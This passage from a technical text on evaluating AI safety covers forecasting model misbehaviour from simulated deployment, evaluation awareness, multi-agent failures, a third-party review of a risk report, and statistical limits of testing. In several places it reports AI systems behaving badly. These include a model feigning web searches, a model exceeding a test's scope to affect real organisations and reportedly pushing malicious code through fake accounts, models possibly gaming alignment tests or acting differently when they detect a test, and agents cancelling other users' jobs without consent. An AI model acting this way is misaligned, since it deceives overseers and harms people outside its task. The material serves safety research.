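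| Change in the observed rate | Closer than conventional tests | Closer than assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 times | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| At least 1.5 times | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| All categories | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

The advantage over conventional tests was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The overall advantage over assuming no change was not significant (p = 0.66), so one of the team's three preregistered hypotheses failed. Simulation was better for the rates that changed most, which developers most need to know about, but nobody knows before release which rates those will be.

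A developer may only want to know whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. When the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. In the categories that the conventional tests also covered, simulation was right 92% of the time and the conventional tests were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method. The audit step did better with the same behaviour, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their audit on a simulated release of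 that model and found that it would have revealed the problem in advance. However, this is only one example, and the behaviour is fairly common.

A forecast can also look accurate while missing a type of deception that the grader cannot recognise, because the same grader counts misbehaviour before and after release and will leave that type out of both counts. Graders for deception often rely on the model's written reasoning, which may be less informative in future models.

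### Whether past traffic resembles future traffic

Deployment simulation assumes that D_Y is close to D_X. To test this, the researchers repeated the simulation for GPT-5.4 with openings from GPT-5.4's own conversations, which became available after its release. This splits the error of the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, into two factors:

r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4→5.2)]

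The first factor compares real and simulated replies to the same kind of traffic, so it measures how well the simulation reproduces the product. The second compares old traffic with new. If the simulation halves a rate and the old traffic doubles it, the two errors cancel out and the forecast will be exactly right despite both.

Most of the large errors came from the first factor, the imperfect reproduction of the product. With a perfect reproduction, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so old traffic was a reasonable guide to new traffic across these releases. The researchers suspect that the main cause of the imperfect reproduction was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since corrected this difference.

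Another comparison used much older conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. With 100,000 of these conversations per model, predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons. Outside researchers could therefore make rough forecasts without access to a company's records, at least for ordinary chat.

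None of this tests the assumption under a large change in what models can do. If a new model can control a user's computer, conversations with the old model will contain few requests to do that. Reweighting cannot help, for the same reason it could not help with an empty cell. Rates of misbehaviour also change between releases, and for the typical category they varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. The researchers now think using only the latest conversations might have worked better.

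The sample also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and all use through other companies' software. It covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample therefore missed many deployments with unusual tools and permissions.

This method may miss problems that build up over a long conversation, because the candidate writes only one reply and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If a new model agrees with the user a little too readily in every reply, its conversations may gradually lead to situations that the old model's conversations never reached. Failures of this kind could include the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but the team does not claim to have captured such effects.

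The method is likely to miss rare failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. As in the fog example, developers could oversample risky conversations and then reweight them, but they would need to know which conversations are risky.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next step depends on the state of files and websites, which may have changed since the original conversation. Developers cannot simply connect an unreleased model to live systems, because the test could cause the harm they are trying to forecast.

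Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model invent the result of each tool call. They tried this on about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. The second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only versions of network services.

To check how realistic the simulation was, they showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing. A better judge might still find differences. The researchers had refined both models' instructions over eight rounds, and they needed complete records of the code, which developers will often lack for their customers' systems.

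### When the test itself changes behaviour

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A language model may respond to signs of a test in its input and so behave differently in testing than in deployment. This kind of mismatch is unusual because the test itself creates it.

Suppose a model recognises a share a of conversations as tests, and misbehaves at rate g in those and at rate u in the rest. Its overall rate is

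a · g + (1 − a) · u

Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. If it shows a behaviour in 0.1% of the conversations it takes for tests (g) and 2% of those it takes for real use (u), testers will measure a rate of about 0.12%. The rate in real use will be about 1.9%, or 16 times as high. If g and u are equal, recognising tests makes no difference to the rate. Testers therefore need to know both how often models recognise tests and how much this changes the models' behaviour.

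Williams and colleagues measured in three ways whether GPT-5.2 recognized tests. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify a finished conversation as a test or real use. They also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade it.

| Measure | Conventional tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
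|---|---|---|
| Separate copy answers "test" | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

The second row covers only tests of alignment, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. The researchers cite two 2025 papers, by Joe Needham and colleagues and by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, that also found much more evaluation awareness in tests than in real use.

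These figures differ so much because they measure different things. A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so during a task, so 99% is closer to an upper limit on a than to an estimate of it. The share of reasoning that mentions a test may be too low, because a model can respond to a cue without writing about it. The separate copy relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Many of its false alarms in real conversations occurred when users were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

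There is less evidence on how much behaviour changes. In the OpenAI study, graders judged that awareness influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. The graders relied on the model's reasoning, and the researchers did not compare the same task with and without signs of a test. Such an experiment could estimate g and u more directly.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in later investigations. AISI and Anthropic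 disagree on whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. Either explanation fits the result, but only better training would make the newer models safer in use.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse in a test than in real use. A model that believes it is in a simulation may be less careful than it would be with real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests whose instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected it to the internet. If those instructions contributed to Claude's misbehaviour, the tests do not measure how often it would attack a system it knew was real.

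Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment tests. A model could have learned which behaviour scores well on a certain kind of task without ever considering whether it is in a test. Making tests harder to recognise would not solve this problem, and the model's score would be weak evidence of how it behaves on unfamiliar tasks.

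### One agent in the test, several in use

A developer may test a model thoroughly as a single agent, and a customer may then deploy nine copies of it as a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements using five Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a project manager agent divided it among eight coder agents, who could not message each other.

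The agents had two goals that they could not both meet. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500. If the program treats t of the 100 test patients, the average cost is

500 + 35t dollars

The budget allows 14 treatments, but 28 patients had sepsis. A program within budget could catch at most half of them, while one that caught 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment measured which goal the agents gave up.

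In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance gaining page views against avoiding misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams scored on safety than single agents running the same model. The safety score for sepsis is the share of cases caught, and for news it is the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
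|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 5 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Tests of a single agent, or of a team on a different task, therefore give little indication of how a team will behave.

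Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read every run's transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Averaged over the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams, but controlling for these behaviours reduced the difference to about four points. This is a statistical association, so some other effect of teamwork could have caused both the missed checks and the missed cases. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

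Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, the combination raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over the ordinary team, compared with 26 for the lead alone and 15 for the specification alone.

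The researchers treat the single agent's choice as the standard, but that choice is not necessarily correct, since catching more cases meant exceeding the budget further. They also tested only Claude models, and every task required a trade-off. The gaps do not measure how often teams do worse in ordinary work.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied a different arrangement, in which each agent serves its own user and all the agents draw on one limited resource. They compared these teams with a single coordinating agent that served everybody. In one of their four settings, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, agents had to merge software changes before a deadline, and in a third, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives the results, as a share of the best possible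 outcome, for teams whose agents could communicate.

| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, which involved shared food orders and travel bookings, the coordinator fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

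When four agents shared the computing budget, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action, but only 10% did when 16 agents shared it. A test with four agents would not have shown most of this decline. Models also failed in different ways. Agents running GPT or Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did.

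Whether agents can communicate is also worth recording, though its effect depends on the setting. In the computing budget setting, the Opus 5 team achieved only 7% of the best outcome without messages. In the clinic setting, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81%) than with them (69.5%).

Paliskara and colleagues improved the teams considerably with remedies suited to each setting. At the clinic, instructions such as not offering urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit raised Opus 5's result from 70.5% to 95.3%, higher than its coordinator's result. Remedies can therefore change the difference between one agent and many, but testers have to include them in the system they run. The scenarios deliberately created competition for resources, so the results do not estimate how often real teams fail. A coordinator may be unavailable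 in practice, because it sees every user's request and some users would not agree to that.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers also have to draw an overall conclusion from their tests and monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covered models that existed in mid-July 2026, including one that Anthropic used only internally, concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment was unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. One limitation it listed was that evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic believed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company had previously rated the risk from misalignment "very low".

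METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

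This is a much weaker endorsement than agreement on "low" might suggest. If limited capability is the main reason for confidence, the conclusion has to be revisited whenever a more capable model appears, and testers need to be able to measure its capability. METR (2026) had already had trouble doing this in June, when it evaluated Mythos 5 before release. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the trend of earlier models and Anthropic had shared some further evidence.

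The October review was also limited in scope. Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. In November, METR published a second review, for which it had much more access to Anthropic's data, but which addressed a different question, the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

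Earlier in the year, METR had used evidence from deployment to make up for weaknesses in the tests. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Developers cannot have this kind of evidence when they decide whether to release a model.

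## What a passed test suite proves

A developer deciding whether to release a system has test results but no record of the system in real use. Passing every test is evidence that failures are rare under the tested conditions. Critics of relying on tests alone argue that this evidence is not enough when a failure could kill someone. Ruling out very rare failures takes too many tests, some conditions will be missing from the tests, models with equal scores can behave differently, and results go out of date. All these points have replies, but the replies help more for some uses than for others.

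### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails in a share p of uses, and testers draw n independent test cases that are representative of those uses. The chance that the system passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough cases to make this chance at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is roughly 3/p.

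| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all passed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

"95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of 0.1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being good enough. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 systems, of which 900 fail in 0.1% of uses and 100 never fail. About 45 of the 900 will pass, along with all 100 that never fail, so about 31% of the systems that pass are not good enough.

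The test also rejects many good systems. One that fails in 0.05% of uses, half the limit, has a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. As Wiesbrock points out, a machine learning system will always make some mistakes, so it may be more realistic to allow a failure or two. Allowing one failure raises the number of tests needed to about 4,740.

Developers who fix a fault and retest need new test cases, because the repaired system may simply have learned the old ones. Even with new cases, a pass is weaker evidence after repeated attempts. If a team submits ten versions that all fail in 0.1% of uses, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

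It also matters whether the tests are independent, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) discusses. If 3,000 test images come from 30 drives, and fog or a dirty lens affects a whole drive at once, the suite may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests. Passing 30 independent tests would only rule out failure rates above about 10%, while passing 3,000 would rule out rates above about 0.1%.

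### Road deaths and flight control

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the bound to self-driving cars. In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. If each mile counts as one test, self-driving cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

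This is the most favourable case because it assumes no deaths. The table shows the miles needed for this goal and two more demanding ones, all with 95% confidence.

| Goal | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
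| Show that a car 20% safer than human drivers is safer, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the car is only 5% safer than human drivers, meeting the last goal for deaths requires 215 billion miles of driving. Crashes are common enough that testing is feasible for at least the first goal, so Kalra and Paddock limit their strongest conclusion to deaths and injuries.

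On a system safety mailing list in 2025, Derek Jones asked why Kalra and Paddock's fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years instead of 400. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. Data from 100,000 cars can show that the cars were safe only after the public has taken the risk.

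The robotaxi company Waymo has since come close to the famous figure. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers. But they drove those miles in service rather than in tests before release. The bound also assumes that the cars and their surroundings stay the same.

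Limits in aviation are stricter. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait over 1.1 million years on average to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Ruling out a higher failure rate with 95% confidence takes three times as long.

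Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence. They were correcting some readers who thought the 1993 paper had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They also wrote that requirements had become stricter. The protection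 system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B had to fail at most once in 10 million demands, while a newer reactor design required at most one failure in a billion. Under the zero-failure bound, demonstrating the first requirement takes about 30 million tests without a failure, and the second takes about 3 billion.

Regulators have usually responded by asking for something other than a measured failure rate. Pai explains that aviation guidelines for conventional software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and require a more rigorous development process for software whose failure would be more severe. Littlewood and Strigini object that good development practice does not guarantee an ultra-reliable system, and that there is little hard evidence of how much it helps.

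### Prior evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only mileage as evidence. Strigini considers this unrealistic, because nobody would develop a car without precautions that give some confidence in its safety before it reaches the road. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior confidence with test results, but the answer may depend heavily on the exact prior distribution, which assessors can rarely justify.

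Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask assessors for less. The assessors state their confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the limit p that they want to demonstrate. The method then finds the least favourable prior distribution consistent with this statement. For failure-free tests, it puts a probability of θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above p. To reach a final confidence of c, testers need approximately this many clean tests:

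n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

The table gives results for 95% final confidence. The middle column uses a limit of 0.1% and a goal of 0.01%. The last column uses the human death rate as the limit and one hundredth of that rate as the goal.

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Clean tests | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 | 476 million |
| 50% | 3,270 | 273 million |
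| 90% | 830 | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million with strong prior evidence and rises to 476 million with weak evidence. The reduction depends on how confident the assessors are before testing. In the last row, they are already 95% confident and need no tests, because they have assumed what they wanted to show. The method also cannot support a limit stricter than ε, however many tests the system passes.

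Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver could be justified by simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They acknowledge that how to support such strong prior beliefs still needs research.

Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that assessors who try to be conservative can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions when failures are recorded in too little detail. In their example, a monitor that decides when to overrule a self-driving car makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, two of them false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records only "four failures", assessors can't tell how many dangers the monitor missed. It may also be unclear whether a decision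 was a mistake. If the monitor makes a car brake and nothing happens, someone has to work out whether the car would have crashed without braking.

### Simulating rare situations

Simulation can reduce the number of tests by skipping the uneventful miles. Suppose a child runs in front of a car once in a million miles, and the car is allowed at most one fatal collision with such a child per 100 million miles. To meet this limit, the car must fail in no more than 1% of these encounters. Showing on the road that it meets the limit takes about 300 million miles, but 299 simulated encounters without a failure are enough to show that the failure rate per encounter is below 1%.

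The saving depends on three assumptions. The estimate of how often children run into the road must be accurate. If they do so once in 100,000 miles instead of once in a million, the demonstrated limit is ten times too low. The simulated encounters must vary in speed, light and visibility as real ones do. And the car must perform as well on the road as in the simulator. If real cameras are noisier, for example, the car might fail in 5% of real encounters after passing every simulated one. Each other dangerous situation needs its own tests, and the calculation leaves out any that nobody has listed.

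Computers can now run enormous numbers of simulated tests. According to Zhao and colleagues, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven 20 million by 2020. Littlewood and Strigini argue that with so many tests, the main doubt is whether the test equipment is right, including the "oracle", the program that judges each result. If the oracle cannot detect a certain failure, a billion passed tests provide no evidence that the failure is rare.

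Accelerated testing saves more time for systems that receive inputs less often. Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test would take at ten inputs a second, using the same one-in-a-billion requirement. A system that receives one input a month in use would need 16 days, and one that receives an input every hour would need 32 years. But a flight control system already receives at least ten inputs a second, so testing at this speed saves no time.

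### Conditions missing from the tests

The bound from 2,995 clean tests applies only to the mix of conditions that the testers sampled. Let b be this bound, and let s be the share of deployment outside the tested conditions. Without any evidence about those cases, the testers cannot exclude that the system always fails in them, so the guaranteed bound is

(1 − s) · b + s

If b is 0.1% and s is 2%, the bound rises to 0.098% + 2%, or about 2.1%. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would lower b to 0.01%, but the guaranteed bound would fall only to about 2.01%. For a language model, a test conversation may count as an untypical condition if the model detects that it is a test.

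*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by the National Research Council, which advised the US government, recommends stating any claim of dependability explicitly, because no system is dependable under all conditions. The claim "fails in less than 0.1% of uses in daylight and dry weather" is much weaker than "fails in less than 0.1% of uses", but 2,995 tests in those conditions can support it.

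The 2.1% bound assumes that the system fails in every untested case, which is unlikely. If it fails in 1% of them, its overall failure rate is at most 0.118%, and if it fails in 20%, at most 0.498%. A few tests can replace much of this guesswork. If the system passes 59 tests drawn from the missing conditions, its failure rate there is below 5%, and the overall bound falls to 0.2%. Both bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence. *CUBICS* (2026) similarly estimates a separate failure rate for each situation instead of a single global rate.

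Testers can also use the zero-failure bound to put an upper limit on s. If 149 randomly chosen inputs from deployment all fall within the tested conditions, s is below 2% with 95% confidence. Before release, though, developers may have no inputs from deployment, or only those from a short trial.

Results from self-driving cars suggest that performance can carry over to new places. In June 2026, Waymo reported on more than 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta, where road layouts and traffic differ from those in Waymo's other cities. Its cars had 86% fewer crashes with injuries than its benchmark for human drivers, and 94% fewer in which an airbag inflated. Both differences were statistically significant.

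Even a perfect record over the same 5.4 million miles would be weak evidence about the most severe crashes, which are the failures that matter most. A human driver would be expected to have about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, so a car no safer than a human would still have about a 30% chance of having none.

An independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But the average may not apply everywhere, because Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception.

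Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a self-driving car must be tested for when it moves to another city. Suppose the car has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, which is enough, given the strong prior evidence described above, to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. If assessors are certain that city B is no more dangerous for the car, they need no further miles. If they are 99% confident, they need about 19 million miles in city B without a death, and if they are 80% confident, about 170 million.

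City B needs more miles than city A did because the assessors had 90% prior confidence that the car met a very strict goal in city A. For city B, they have only their belief that the car is no less safe there than in city A. An 80% belief leaves a 20% chance that it is less safe, and no amount of driving in city A can remove this doubt.

### Models with equal scores

Different rules can produce the same held-out score, so a good score does not prove that a model has learned the right rule and will work in new conditions. The earlier model that treated sunlight as a sign of a rose erred on 5.8% of photographs like its training data, but on 36.2% in the garden. A model that ignored the light might err on 5.8% in both places, and the two models would get the same score on a held-out test.

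In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained each group of models on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. The models in each group had nearly equal held-out scores, but their scores differed more in tests of conditions that were rare or absent in training. For example, models that detect retinopathy varied most on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

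Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen had already found an extreme case in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on held-out examples ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

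Later work suggests that such large differences are not universal. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues compared many image models and found that, on several datasets, models with better held-out scores also reliably scored better on shifted data. On other datasets the relationship was weak. Damien Teney and colleagues (2023) reported real datasets on which the two scores were sometimes inversely related, so the model with the best held-out score could be a worse choice for deployment.

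The zero-failure bound still holds when a model is underspecified, because it assumes nothing about what rule the model has learned. But underspecification weakens the argument that an untested condition is probably harmless because the model did well in other conditions. It also means that a test result applies to one trained model, not to the training method. If developers train the model again with the same code and data, they have to repeat the tests for unusual conditions.

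### How test evidence ages

Even a model that stays the same can become less reliable as its users, equipment or surroundings change. If 2% of a system's uses come to involve conditions that nobody tested, the guaranteed bound rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. The standard for comparison can also change. US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. To show that it matches the 1994 rate, a car would need to drive about 173 million miles without a death, which is too few to show that it matches the 2013 rate.

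After an update, the existing evidence concerns a version that is no longer in use. Zhao and colleagues warn against assuming that an update will improve the system because earlier ones did. A reliability curve can rise for years even though some updates make the system worse, and a forecast based on the curve will not reveal a bad update until failures begin.

They are particularly critical of using disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from a self-driving car during road tests, to measure safety. Fewer disengagements may mean the car has improved, but they may also mean drivers trust the car too much and intervene too late. Drivers also take over when there is no danger, for instance because the ride is uncomfortable. A company judged by this number has an incentive to reduce disengagements instead of accidents.

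Regression tests, which repeat old tests on a new version, can carry over some of the earlier evidence. If the old suite was a representative sample and the developers did not use it to improve the new version, passing it again gives the same bound as before. But developers often study the failed cases and correct the model until it passes. The suite then works like training data and may overstate how reliable the new version is on other inputs. Hiding part of the suite from the developers delays this problem.

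Comparing the two versions directly can save a lot of labelling. A new version can be wrong only where the old one was also wrong or where their answers differ, so

error of new version ≤ error of old version + share of inputs on which they differ

Suppose the old flower model is wrong on at most 5% of visitors' photographs, and the old and new versions give the same name to each of 299 randomly chosen photographs. Then the two versions differ on less than 1% of visitors' photographs, so the new version is wrong on at most 6%. Again, the confidence in both bounds together is at least 90%. This check doesn't require anyone to label the 299 photographs.

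If the versions differ more often, a botanist can label only the photographs on which they disagree. If they disagree on 3% of 10,000 photographs, the botanist labels 300. These labels show how many mistakes the update corrected and how many it introduced, and so whether the new version is better overall. But the check assumes that the bound for the old version still applies. If the visitors' photographs have changed, the garden needs a new labelled sample.

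The calculation for a second city also applies to a software update. If the old version has driven 69 million clean miles and developers are 99% confident that the update has not made the car less safe, they need about 19 million more. That is considerably fewer than they would need without the earlier evidence, but a company that updates its software every month would have to drive that many miles every month and have good grounds for its 99% confidence each time.

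### Decisions that testing can support alone

The formula for missing conditions gives a simple criterion. If L is the highest acceptable failure rate, a passed suite is enough even in the worst case when

(1 − s) · b + s ≤ L

The garden accepts wrong names for up to 10% of photographs. If tests show an error rate of at most 5%, and 2% of photographs are unlike anything tested, the app misnames at most 6.9% of photographs, even if it gets all the unfamiliar ones wrong. The garden can therefore release the app based on its tests. A visitor who gets the wrong name for a flower loses little, and the staff can withdraw the app the same day. But if visitors used the app to decide which plants were safe to eat, the garden would need a much lower limit, and the same tests would not be enough.

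For road deaths, L is about one in 100 million miles. In the worst case, s would have to be smaller than that, so testers would need to be sure that their tests left out less than one mile in 100 million. No test programme can establish this for public roads. The developers therefore need other evidence, either that the system will cope with unfamiliar conditions or that something else will prevent a failure from causing harm.

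Testing can also support a limited trial where it could not support a full release, because a trial that can end after a few dozen uses needs much less evidence than a release to thousands of users. If we assume before testing that every failure rate is equally likely, then after n tests without a failure, the chance of m further uses without one is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 2,995 clean tests, there is a 95% chance that the next 157 uses will be free of failures, but only a 50% chance that the next 2,996 will be. The starting assumption is debatable, and the trial must take place under the tested conditions.

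Reversibility matters only if people can notice a failure and undo its effects in time. A company can withdraw a program that sends emails, but it cannot recall the emails already sent. Low average harm per failure is not enough either if the same fault affects everyone at once. A wrong address is easy to correct in one customer's record but may not be in a million.

Tests can justify withholding a system much more easily than releasing it. One reproducible failure to stop for a pedestrian may be enough reason to withhold it, even if the test case did not come from a representative sample. Where the evidence for release falls short but the expected benefits are large, Littlewood and Strigini suggest openly accepting a less strict requirement, at least at first. They regard this as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by claiming more than their tests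 can show.

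## Failures that system design should catch

When tests alone cannot justify a release, engineers can build some protection into the system. The flower app can ask for another picture when the first is badly blurred, and a car can stop driving itself in fog. These measures reduce the harm the model's mistakes can do, though they don't make the model more accurate.

### Four questions for sorting failures

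Four questions help to decide whether a test, the design or the organisation's process should catch a failure:

1. Can developers name the condition in advance?
2. Can testers reproduce it?
3. Can the system recognise it during use?
4. Can the design contain the harm?

A test before release is enough if developers can name and reproduce a condition that causes failures, and one repair fixes the problem permanently. If the condition will keep occurring but the system can recognise it, the design should include a runtime monitor, which checks inputs, outputs or operating conditions during use, and a fallback, which is the safer behaviour that follows an alarm. If the system cannot recognise the condition, the design can still limit the damage, but people have to catch the remaining failures.

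| Failure | Predictable? | Testable? | Recognisable in use? | Harm containable? | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flower app needs more memory than the device has | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Test |
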